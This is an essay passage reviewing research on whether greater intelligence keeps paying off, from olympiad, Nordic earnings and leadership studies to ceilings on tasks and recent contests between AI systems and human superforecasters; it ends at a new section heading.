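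Among people admitted to an elite programme, qualities other than ability help to distinguish those who achieve the most. In 1992 researchers recruited 714 doctoral students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at leading American universities. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow checked on them at about age 50 to see who had become a leader in these fields, such as a full professor at a top research university or the head of a technology company. As students, the leaders had been more interested in science and less interested in other subjects, and they had put more time into their careers. They had also scored higher on self-confidence, dominance and creative personality. The universities had already chosen these students largely for their ability, so the findings don't show that ability had stopped mattering.

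*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, followed 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on a test of ability before age 13. By their mid-thirties, they had been about as successful as the doctoral students, for example in securing academic posts at top universities. The childhood test had identified people about as promising as those whom elite programmes chose ten years later with much more information.

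### Mathematics olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils, with up to six from each country. It has six problems worth seven points each, and few contestants come close to the maximum of 42. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16, so the strongest contestants could still score well above the rest. About 22 percent went on to earn a doctorate in maths.

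Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a maths doctorate, 2.6 percent more maths publications and 4.5 percent more citations. Ten extra points would thus correspond to about 30 percent more publications and more than 50 percent more citations. Part of the gain comes from high scorers being more likely to become mathematicians, but most of it remains among the 1,023 contestants who earned a doctorate. In that group, each point was associated with 2 percent more publications and 4 percent more citations. Higher scorers also did better than lower scorers who had competed in the same year and attended the same graduate school.

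There was no sign of a plateau among the best contestants. Among gold medallists, roughly the top 8 percent, those with more points were more likely to earn a doctorate and had more publications and citations. In the appendix to the final version of the paper, Agarwal and Gaulé (2020) show that each point on the two hardest problems was associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for each point on the other four.

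Winning a medal might also help a pupil's later career directly, by making them more confident or getting them into a better university. Olympiad scores would then predict success even if they had nothing to do with talent for research. Agarwal and Gaulé tested this by comparing contestants just above and just below the cut-offs for medals. In 2000, for example, a contestant with 30 points won gold and one with 29 won silver, although their ability was almost the same. If medals themselves helped, careers should improve suddenly at the cut-off. They found no such jump. A better medal raised the chance of a doctorate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −3.5 to +6.3. A better medal could therefore still raise that chance by as much as six percentage points, but this can't explain why scores predict success among people with the same medal.

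Training is harder to rule out. National teams hold training camps where pupils practise on old problems, and a teenager who enjoys doing this for hundreds of hours may also be more willing to spend years on a research problem. The score would then partly measure commitment. Agarwal and Gaulé accept that what they call talent could come from innate ability, practice or both. In their study, small differences in problem-solving skill at 18 predict large differences in later work, but we can't tell from it how much of that link would remain among people who had trained equally hard.

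The Fields Medal is the most prestigious award in mathematics, and former olympiad medallists won 14 of the 26 given between 1994 and 2018. Among people with a maths doctorate, olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten best programmes. But fewer than a dozen of the 4,710 contestants won one, so the true ratio could easily be much lower or higher.

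*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaulé and Jiang, 2025) extended the comparison to olympiads in other sciences and to the world's most prestigious science prizes. About 1,000 pupils a year win olympiad medals, and they go on to win 10 percent of these prizes. Three in 100 gold medallists in mathematics eventually win one, 60 times the rate among alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Part of this gap must reflect interest, because people who spent their teens on olympiad problems are more likely than MIT alumni to try to become researchers. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about returns to ability than the differences among contestants are.

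### Long odds and lost opportunities

Even the most able people rarely achieve anything extraordinary. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (2014) reports on 1,650 people who had been in the top 1 percent in mathematical reasoning at 13. About four decades later, they had together obtained 681 patents and published 7,572 peer-reviewed articles, but only 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university. These odds are relevant to someone choosing a career, but they do not show that ability stops mattering, because an advantage can make a small chance many times larger and still leave it small.

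Ability also explains little of the variation in who succeeds. Olympiad scores alone account for about 8 percent of the differences between contestants in doctorates, publications and citations. Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied inventors in Finland using visuospatial IQ scores from the army's entrance exam. Agarwal and Gaulé describe the correlation between these scores and becoming an inventor as significant but relatively weak.

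A weak correlation is almost inevitable when the outcome is so rare. Suppose that 1 percent of men become inventors and that inventors' IQs follow the usual bell curve but are 15 points higher on average. The correlation between IQ and being an inventor would be only 0.10, and IQ would explain 1 percent of the variation. Yet a man with an IQ of 130 would be about seven times as likely to become an inventor as a man with an IQ of 100, and the chances would keep rising above 130. The weak Finnish correlation is therefore consistent with large returns to ability, including at the top, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

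Opportunity also matters a great deal. Children of poor parents are much less likely to become inventors in both Finland and the United States. Among olympiad contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a maths doctorate than those from rich countries, a difference as large as that associated with scoring 15 points lower. They also published 35 percent less. Contestants from poor countries were less likely to have competed more than once, which suggests that they had trained less and that intensive training had not inflated their scores.

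Ability could also look more important than it is if the most able children get better teaching. In the study of precocious youth, participants who had taken part in more advanced courses, competitions and similar activities before college later earned more doctorates and patents, even after researchers took some account of their maths ability. Lubinski and Benbow report that gifted pupils who had moved through school faster later produced more creative work than equally able pupils who had not. If the children with the highest scores received more of this help, some of their later advantage came from their education. This objection is weaker for the olympiad results because they hold among people who attended the same graduate school, but those people may still have had very different childhoods.

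## Income and leadership among the most able people

The Nordic countries have unusually good data on ability and income. For decades their armies tested most young men, and official registers show what the same men earned later, including the top earners whom surveys usually miss. Researchers have used these data to test whether ability still matters at the top of the income distribution, and they reached opposite conclusions for Sweden than for Finland and Norway.

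### The Swedish plateau

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,387 Swedish-born men who had taken the army's compulsory test at 18 or 19. The test covered verbal comprehension, technical understanding, spatial ability and logic. They compared each man's score with his average wage over 11 years, from about age 35 to 45.

The army sorted scores into nine bands. Under the standard definition, band 5 is centred on the average and each band is half an SD wide, except the two at the ends. Band 9 contains the about 4 percent of people who score more than 1.75 SDs above average, which corresponds to an IQ of 126 or more. A man with an IQ of 127 therefore gets the same score as one with an IQ of 160.

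Average ability rose strongly with wages in the middle of the distribution but stopped rising above about €60,000 a year, roughly the top tenth of earners. This plateau was at one SD above average according to the paper's abstract, but "under a standard deviation above the mean" according to a passage quoted in *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* (Hedrih, 2023). The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, despite earning about twice as much, according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works. Ability also levelled off among the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly.

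Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute the plateau to family background and luck. They build on a model by Denrell and Liu in which simulated people attempt something repeatedly and each success makes the next one more likely. According to a summary on the blog Oikofuge, early luck helps moderately skilled people much more than very skilled people, who succeed most of the time anyway. Because moderately skilled people are also far more common, the most successful people in the model have less skill on average than people who did merely well.

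The Swedish study shows how able men are at each wage, but working out what able men earn also requires knowing how widely scores vary among top earners. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve in the population, and that it also follows a bell curve in each of the top ten percentiles of earners, with an average of 0.8 SD above the population's. A man's chance of being in the top 1 percent of earners would then be:

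| The man's ability | If top earners' scores have an SD of 0.9 | If top earners' scores have an SD of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| +2 SD | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| +3 SD | 5.0% | 0.9% |

In both columns, average ability stays exactly the same across the top tenth of earners. But the ablest men have by far the best chance of reaching the top 1 percent in the first column and the worst chance in the second.

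### Finland and Norway

Within a month, the economist Marko Terviö repeated the analysis on Finnish men born between 1962 and 1974 (*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, 2023). The Finnish army tests conscripts on arithmetic, verbal reasoning and visual patterns, and also sorts the results into nine bands. Terviö measured earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45.

Among the bottom 90 percent of earners, the Finnish and Swedish graphs look very similar, with average ability flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings and then rising. In Finland it keeps rising to the top. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored on average at about the 60th percentile of the test, men at the 90th at about the 68th, and men in the top 1 percent at about the 80th. The share of men in the highest ability band also rose, to 29 percent among the top 1 percent of earners. In Sweden that share was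 flat above the 90th percentile of earnings and fell steeply above the 97th. The width of the bands doesn't explain the difference, because Terviö found the same shape with a much finer score.

Terviö also found that men's earnings rose with ability at every level, in almost a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile and slightly faster above that. The true rise at the top may be steeper, because in the wage data every wage in the top 1 percent is replaced by the median of that group.

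*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) extended the comparison to Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country. Results in the two countries were very similar. The top 1 percent of earners scored 1 SD higher on average than median earners, who scored about 0.5 SD higher than the bottom 1 percent. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any low scorers were among the top earners. Average ability rose fastest among the highest earners, and average earnings rose fastest among the highest scorers.

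Whether average ability rises more steeply among top earners depends, however, on the scale used for earnings. Suppose we place earnings ranks on a bell curve and average ability rises with them in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.375. Average ability would then be 0.32 SD above the mean at the 80th percentile of earnings, 0.48 SD at the 90th and 1.0 SD in the top 1 percent. The last figure matches the gap between top and median earners in Finland and Norway. Plotted against percentiles, the same line bends sharply upwards near the end, because the step from the 90th percentile to the top 1 percent is three times as large on a bell curve as the step from the 80th to the 90th. The Finnish and Norwegian results are strong evidence against a plateau within the range the tests can measure, but they don't show that an extra SD of ability is worth more at the top than in the middle.

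Top earners in these results average 1 SD above median earners, which corresponds to an IQ of roughly 115. About one person in six reaches that level, so the results don't show that top earners are brilliant. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* nevertheless links the results to the claim that the very top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart.

### Why the countries might differ

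Luck and family background can't explain the disagreement by themselves, because they presumably affect careers in Finland and Norway too. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation. The top 1 percent in the Swedish study was only about 590 men, but the margin of error for their average score is less than 0.1 SD. The difference must come from the countries or from how the researchers chose and measured the men.

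Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income* concludes that high ability pays off late in a career and that the Swedish study measured men's incomes too early. It cites separate Swedish graphs for men's 2nd, 10th and 20th years at work. By year 20, average ability still seemed to rise with income at the top, only more slowly, so the curve would flatten without reaching a plateau. But the main Swedish result covers the same ages as the Finnish one, so age can explain at most part of the gap between them.

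Terviö considers whether the two armies tested different men. Sweden tested men before service, including those who never served, while Finland tested men who had already started. The Finnish data lack scores for up to 15 percent of top earners. To hide a plateau, these missing men would have had to score at the very bottom of the test. Only then would the average ability of the top 1 percent of earners fall from the 80th percentile to the 68th, where men at the 90th percentile of earnings stand. Terviö also speculates that future top earners in Sweden might have made less effort on the test, but has no direct evidence of this.

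Another possibility is that the Swedish sample was unusual. The study started with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, and about 9 percent of them met its other conditions. Some had taken the army test between 1971 and 1977, so they were at least 32 when the study counted them as new entrants. Men who start late, or whose earlier work the study did not count, may have unusual careers. The study also required an unbroken 11-year record, but a similar restriction made little difference in Finland.

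The Swedish study measured income as wages, which may also have affected its results. Business owners can often take money out of their companies as dividends, or leave it there and let the company grow in value. If the ablest high earners do this more than others, their wages will understate what they earn. A 2023 post on the blog Wash Park Prophet raises the same point about business profits and royalties. In Finland, leaving out self-employment income hardly changed the results, but that check did not add income from capital.

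Finally, Swedish pay is unusually equal. NBER's *Wage Compression Drives Nordic Income Equality* (2025) gives the variance of log wages as 0.086 in Sweden, 0.109 in Norway, 0.117 in Finland and 0.369 in the United States. When wages are close together, small chance differences in pay can change a man's rank. But this should weaken the link between pay rank and ability throughout the distribution, whereas the Swedish and Finnish graphs differ only at the top.

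Terviö called the difference a mystery, and none of these explanations resolves it. The Finnish and Norwegian results deserve more weight because they come from two countries, cover far more men and also show what able men earn. Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it may be an exception.

### Chief executives

Chief executives are a useful test because their pay is so high. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) combined data on nearly all male chief executives of Swedish companies with army records of their cognitive ability, height and noncognitive ability (such as emotional stability and social skill) at 18. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 percent of the population on the three traits combined. Chief executives differed from other highly skilled professionals most in noncognitive ability.

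In the 2014 version of the paper, the researchers contrast this with pay, where chief executives of large companies were in the top 0.2 percent. For every man paid that much, about 25 had traits at least as good as the median chief executive's. The traits explained less than a quarter of the difference between chief executives' pay and the population's.

This mismatch does not show that the traits stop mattering at the top. On a bell curve, the top 0.2 percent starts about 2.9 standard deviations above average, and the top 5 percent starts about 1.6 above. If pay and the combined traits had a correlation of about 0.57, which is fairly strong for this field, we would expect men who just reach the top 0.2 percent in pay to be on the edge of the top 5 percent in traits. Adams and colleagues also found that chief executives with better traits earned more, in close to a straight line, although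 the correlation was fairly low. This finding, also from Sweden, fits poorly with the idea that talent makes no difference among the country's top earners. But it concerns three traits together, so it can't show what cognitive ability contributes on its own.

### What pay leaves out

Pay depends on what employers want and can afford as well as on what a worker can do. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, Böhm used Swedish and American data to study the surge in financial-sector wages. Finance workers had not become more talented, either on average or at the top, and Böhm concludes that they were capturing a growing share of the industry's excess profits. A graph of pay against ability that included many finance workers would show large differences in pay with no matching differences in ability.

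The market value of a skill also changes over time. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) followed half a million Finnish men from 2001 to 2015. The pay advantage from cognitive skills shrank, while the advantage from noncognitive skills grew, mainly because extraversion became more valuable. Research described by CEPR, a network of economists, similarly found that among Swedish men born between 1962 and 1975, logical reasoning raised pay less for those born later. This could have happened because reasoning became less scarce or employers needed it less, even if it still improved a person's work as much as before.

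Able people may also choose work that pays less. Keuschnigg and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that academia is "neither the best-paid nor the most prestigious professional field" (quoted in Low 2023, *You're right*). Income will flatten at high ability if many of the most able men become mathematicians, even if they would have been the best bankers.

These problems mostly make ability look less useful than it is, but others make it look more useful. In Finland, cognitive and noncognitive scores correlated at 0.41, and earnings rose similarly with both. Part of what able men earn may therefore be a reward for confidence or drive, and pay also depends partly on rank relative to others. The rise in Finnish and Norwegian earnings at the top shows that the market still rewards something able men have, but it doesn't show how much better their work is.

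### Leaders and followers

Leadership is where researchers have the clearest theoretical reason to expect too much ability to do harm. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a leader's influence depends on how the leader's intelligence compares with the group's. If solving problems were all that counted, a more intelligent leader would always have more influence, though with diminishing returns. Someone who moves from the group's average to one standard deviation above it overtakes 34 percent of the members, and moving up another standard deviation overtakes only 14 percent more.

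Simonton added two complications. The first is that members can't follow the reasoning of someone far above them, and he put the limit at about 1 SD. The second is that members who are more intelligent than the leader will find fault and may become rivals. Influence is then the share of members who are below the leader but close enough to understand, minus the share who are above the leader:

| Leader's position relative to the group's average | Below the leader and able to follow | Above the leader | Difference |
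|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| +0.5 SD | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7.4 |
| +1.2 SD | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1 |
| +2 SD | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| +3 SD | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

If Φ(*x*) is the share of the group below a leader who is *x* SDs above average, the leader's influence is 2Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1) − 1. On a bell curve, influence peaks at *x* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2 SDs (18 IQ points) above average. If people could follow someone 2 SDs above them instead of 1, the peak would move only to about 1.35 SDs.

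The best IQ for a leader therefore depends on the group. In a group with an average IQ of 100, the ideal leader has an IQ of about 118, and in a group with an average of 110, about 128. The ideal is lower when members mainly want emotional support and higher when they mainly want a task done. The model also assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say. If they could do so without seeming condescending or shallow, members' understanding would no longer limit their influence, which would keep rising with ability.

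*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) reports the first direct test. The study covered 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, 171 of whom had scores from a supervised 12-minute intelligence test. Altogether, 2,905 subordinates, colleagues and bosses anonymously rated the managers on behaviour such as inspiring people, setting strategy and helping others do their work. The researchers assumed that the subordinates had an average IQ of about 106 and predicted that ratings would peak for managers with an IQ of 124.

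Ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120, and chance could explain the difference from the predicted peak. They followed the predicted curve on eight of the ten kinds of effective leadership. On average, a straight-line relationship with intelligence explained 0.5 percent of the variation in ratings, and allowing for the curve explained a further 3.4 percent. The British Psychological Society notes that the decline was clear beyond an IQ of 128. The researchers had also predicted that very intelligent managers would more often lead in harmful ways, such as neglecting their duties, but found no such effect.

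The evidence for an actual decline is weak. If the managers' scores followed a bell curve, only about 40 of the 171 had an IQ above 120, and about 15 were above 128. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which has to fall after its peak. Data that rise and then level off can also produce a parabola with a peak, so the result does not clearly distinguish a decline from a plateau. The theory is about the gap in intelligence between leader and group, which the study did not measure because nobody tested the subordinates.

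The ratings also measure the impression managers make on others. Antonakis and colleagues warn against concluding that high intelligence doesn't matter for leadership. They expect the peak to be much higher for chief executives, whose work is more task-focused. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that very intelligent leaders would have fewer problems in strategic roles, where others judge them mainly on whether they meet targets.

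Antonakis and colleagues cite Simonton's finding that estimates of American presidents' intelligence had a correlation of 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, but that the brightest presidents had won by the narrowest margins. The data covered only 41 presidents, and a president's reputation could easily affect both the estimate of his intelligence and the rating of his performance. Still, Simonton's theory would predict this pattern if intelligence improved a president's decisions but made him harder for voters to follow. If people judge a leader by whether they can follow the reasoning, their judgement is least reliable when the leader is furthest above them in intelligence. A fall in approval is then poor evidence that the leader's decisions have become worse.

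## Tasks that limit what more intelligence can gain

The evidence from people mostly shows that greater ability keeps improving results as far up as researchers can measure it. Some writers still expect these gains to level off not far above the best people. They think most tasks have a ceiling and that skilled people already come close to it.

Chollet similarly describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound in posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion reproduces. The idea goes back to his 2019 paper, which, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner picks up skills on unfamiliar tasks. More intelligent learners get more skill out of the same experience, but a given amount of experience contains only so much to learn.

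A guessing game illustrates such a bound. One player picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Trying the numbers one by one takes about 500 questions on average. Halving the remaining range each time takes at most ten, and no strategy can guarantee success with nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 numbers. A player clever enough to use halving saves hundreds of questions on average, but even a far more intelligent player could not guarantee success in fewer than ten.

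Chollet accepts that even smart people fall short of the optimum on their own. He also expects machines to have faster processing and perfect memory, but thinks people can mostly get the same benefits from external tools. Smith doubts this, because people who work together can only use patterns that one of them can notice and explain to the others. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but calls the rest of the argument "mostly wrong". An optimum can exist without people being near it, and Chollet does not measure how far away they are.

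The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the limit of possible performance on many tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human performance. At chess, people cannot compute enough, so a faster machine beats them easily. In writing, the limit is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is missing knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that "most tasks aren't like chess", and that on many of them most of the remaining error is irreducible because the outcome is partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of people with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

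Smith similarly suggested in 2025 that people may specialize in finding patterns in sparse data and may already be near the theoretical maximum there. He imagines that Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but sounds like a fairly smart ordinary man when discussing where to have lunch. An AI could become far better than Tao at mathematics without ever becoming much better than a thoughtful person at recommending films. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, thinks of reasoning as filling the gaps between known facts. This works extremely well in coding and mathematics, where the gaps are orderly and answers are easy to check. But most of what matters depends on complex systems, where a smarter reasoner still needs new facts that reasoning alone does not produce.

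### Why tasks have ceilings

Randomness, missing data, chaos and perfect play can each limit performance on a task, and greater intelligence can help more with some of these limits than with others.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. We score forecasts by their squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster says 0.7. Seven times in ten the event happens and the squared error is 0.09, and three times in ten it doesn't and the squared error is 0.49, which gives an average of 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 averages 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 averages 0.25. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, then

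expected squared error = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part is irreducible error. The second is the square of the forecaster's mistake, so it becomes small well before the mistake disappears. The person who says 0.6 is ten percentage points off but has made three quarters of the possible improvement over knowing nothing.

However, the amount of irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, separate error that comes from a lack of knowledge from inherent randomness that no model could capture. They warn that claims about irreducible error hold only for a particular set of information. Suppose half of all politicians seeking re-election are secretly ill. Healthy ones win 95 percent of the time and ill ones 45 percent, so 70 percent win overall. A forecaster who can't tell them apart can do no better than 0.21,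 but one who knows who is ill averages about 0.15. Nobody can deduce who is ill from facts unrelated to illness, but an intelligent forecaster might think of counting each politician's cancelled public appearances.

Chaos is a different problem, because it can defeat a forecaster even when nothing is random and the data are excellent. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow by a constant factor in each period. If they double every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

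*d* × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error) days

Each halving of the initial error therefore adds only *d* days. In an invented system where errors double every two days, the numbers are:

| Initial error as a share of the largest tolerable error | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1/32 | 10 days |
| 1/64 | 12 days |
| 1/1,024 | 20 days |
| About 1 in a million | 40 days |

Extending a forecast from 10 days to 20 requires measurements 32 times as precise, and extending it from 20 days to 40 requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* quotes Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the term "butterfly effect", who concluded that precise forecasts of the very distant future "would seem to be nonexistent". An intelligent forecaster might design better instruments or make better use of existing measurements, but each improvement would extend the forecast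 only a little.

In games where players have already found perfect play, such as tic-tac-toe or counting to 21, more intelligence gains nothing against an opponent who also plays perfectly. But a player who understands people can steer a weaker opponent towards positions where they are likely to make a mistake, and so win games that perfect play by both sides would draw.

Limits on prediction also limit many other skills. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence, points out that hacking and social manipulation consist partly of predicting how computers and people will respond. It concludes that if prediction is very hard to improve, an AI could not set off explosive growth in its own intelligence. But prediction may be much harder to improve in some areas than in others. Even if an AI could not forecast elections well, it might still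 be good at predicting which changes to its own design will work.

### AI against human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is unusually easy to test, because several organisations score people and AI systems on the same kinds of question. The human benchmark is a small group called superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to be much better than others at predicting political and economic events.

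Their AI rivals are mostly language models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander asked one such system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7 percent, citing 212 sources. A competing system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent.

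The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores forecasters on an index described in Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). A forecaster who is always certain and always right gets 100, and one who always says 50 percent gets 50. In October 2026, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8. Harford's examples imply that the average squared error was about 0.097 for superforecasters and 0.138 for ordinary people. We don't know how much of the 0.097 is irreducible. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, but notes that nobody has found where it lies.

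The Forecasting Research Institute first announced this result in July. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, though the difference was well within the margin of error. These questions often require judgement about one-off events.

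The comparison has serious weaknesses. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty, and it admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their predictions, although teams usually do better than individuals. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a stake in the outcome, but its point about teams is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams.

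Another problem is that forecasters could see the current market price when they answered market questions, so good forecasts may be little more than copies of it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August, 442 of the human and AI forecasters with enough completed questions had done worse than the market price, and none had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This could mean that market prices are already close to the ceiling, or that both mostly followed the market, in which case their equal scores show little about their own judgement.

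The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a cleaner test. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and Metaculus hides their predictions from the bots. It then combines the professionals' answers into one forecast, does the same for the ten best bots, and compares the two. In spring 2026 it used 99 questions, on subjects ranging from elections to how many cars Tesla would deliver. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far, where zero means that the two teams did equally well:

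| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Chance could easily explain the professionals' narrow lead in both 2026 seasons. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning the summer cup. By September an AI had won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

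None of these contests scores geopolitical questions separately. In July, Alexander's best guess was that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. By November, he thought AI equalled or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). The experts he spoke to still considered it worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

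Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far. AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, but no contest shows that it meaningfully outperforms them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, which is premature for forecasting. But AI would also score level with the best people if it were on its way past them, and the bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year. An earlier analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, estimated that language models' squared error was falling by about 0.016 a year. AI should be clearly ahead before long if it keeps improving at that rate, but if it stalls at the level of the best people, the case for a ceiling near that level will be much stronger. Alexander expects the matter to be settled within two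 years.

### Hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. This gain came in a field where we might expect experts to be close to the limit of what is possible, if they are anywhere. Weather is a standard example of chaos, and meteorologists have spent decades improving their forecasts with quick feedback on every one.

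The gain probably came mostly from a better model of how storms develop, not from better measurements. If so, earlier methods left some of the available information unused. The result also fits how chaotic systems behave, since a large improvement in accuracy extends a forecast only a little. In the invented system above, cutting the initial error by 30 percent would add about one day. But an extra day can make a great difference to a city that has to evacuate. DeepMind's model is a specialised system, so its success shows that better forecasts were possible, but not that a more intelligent meteorologist would have produced them.

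### What a ceiling leaves open

Even close to a ceiling, a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot. In the earlier example, predicting 0.7 instead of 0.6 reduces the expected squared error by only 0.01. But suppose the probability implied by a prediction market is 0.6, so a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents. Someone who knows the true probability is 0.7 makes an average profit of 10 cents per contract. If they stake a quarter of their money on each such bet in turn, 100 bets will typically multiply it almost ninefold, and about 500 will turn $35 into $2 million.

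The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had made this much from $35 on the market Kalshi in seven months. An edge of this size could easily go unnoticed in a tournament. On Metaculus's logarithmic scoring scale, the edge in the example would be worth about 2.2 points per question, less than the spring comparison's margin of error of 3.6 points. Two forecasters could thus appear to tie even if one could make a fortune betting against the other. Such profits depend on being ahead of competitors, though. The founder did not expect to repeat his gains, because his system had already made the easy profits and competitors with similar systems had arrived.

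A ceiling on one task also says little about how many other tasks become possible. Suppose a gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten on three kinds of task:

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 50% | 91% | 409 |
| 1% | 9% | 82 |

Someone who studied only the first kind of task would conclude that more ability hardly helps. Lists of things people already do well are biased the same way, because people rarely build jobs around tasks they almost always fail at. How much society gains from greater intelligence depends heavily on how many valuable tasks resemble those in the second and third rows, and nobody has counted them.

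Collecting more data can also raise some ceilings. Refining rare earths cheaply depends on many small tricks that Chinese companies have built up over four decades. Smith imagines American refiners recording everything their workers and machines do, so that AI can suggest many small experiments and learn from the results. These experiments would supply the new facts that Sosin says reasoning cannot produce. Smith thinks this approach would depend more on AI's ability to handle data quickly than on its intelligence, so the example provides little evidence about returns to ability.

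Acting on the world can bypass a limit on prediction. Harford quotes the writer Carissa Véliz as saying that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to put them there. Likewise, anyone with a good thermostat can forecast the indoor temperature on a particular day next year, though nobody can forecast the temperature outdoors. A system that couldn't predict a market or an election any better than people might still be better at influencing it.

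People have also misjudged where ceilings are. For decades, researchers tried to reduce human language to simple rules and made little progress, until language models learned to write fluently by picking up patterns that nobody could state. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he thought they were close. He now believed that people often rely on judgement only because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He also argues that AI forecasters are not near their ceiling, because some of their faults, such as being unable to read certain web pages, should be easy to fix. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but such faults are clearly not irreducible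 error.

Superforecasters have a similar record on AI itself. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. He cites their summer 2026 forecast, which gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of that year. Forecasters could correct an error that always runs in the same direction, so the best of them have not reached the limit of what anyone could predict, at least on this subject.

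## Contests and research, where an advantage can keep growing

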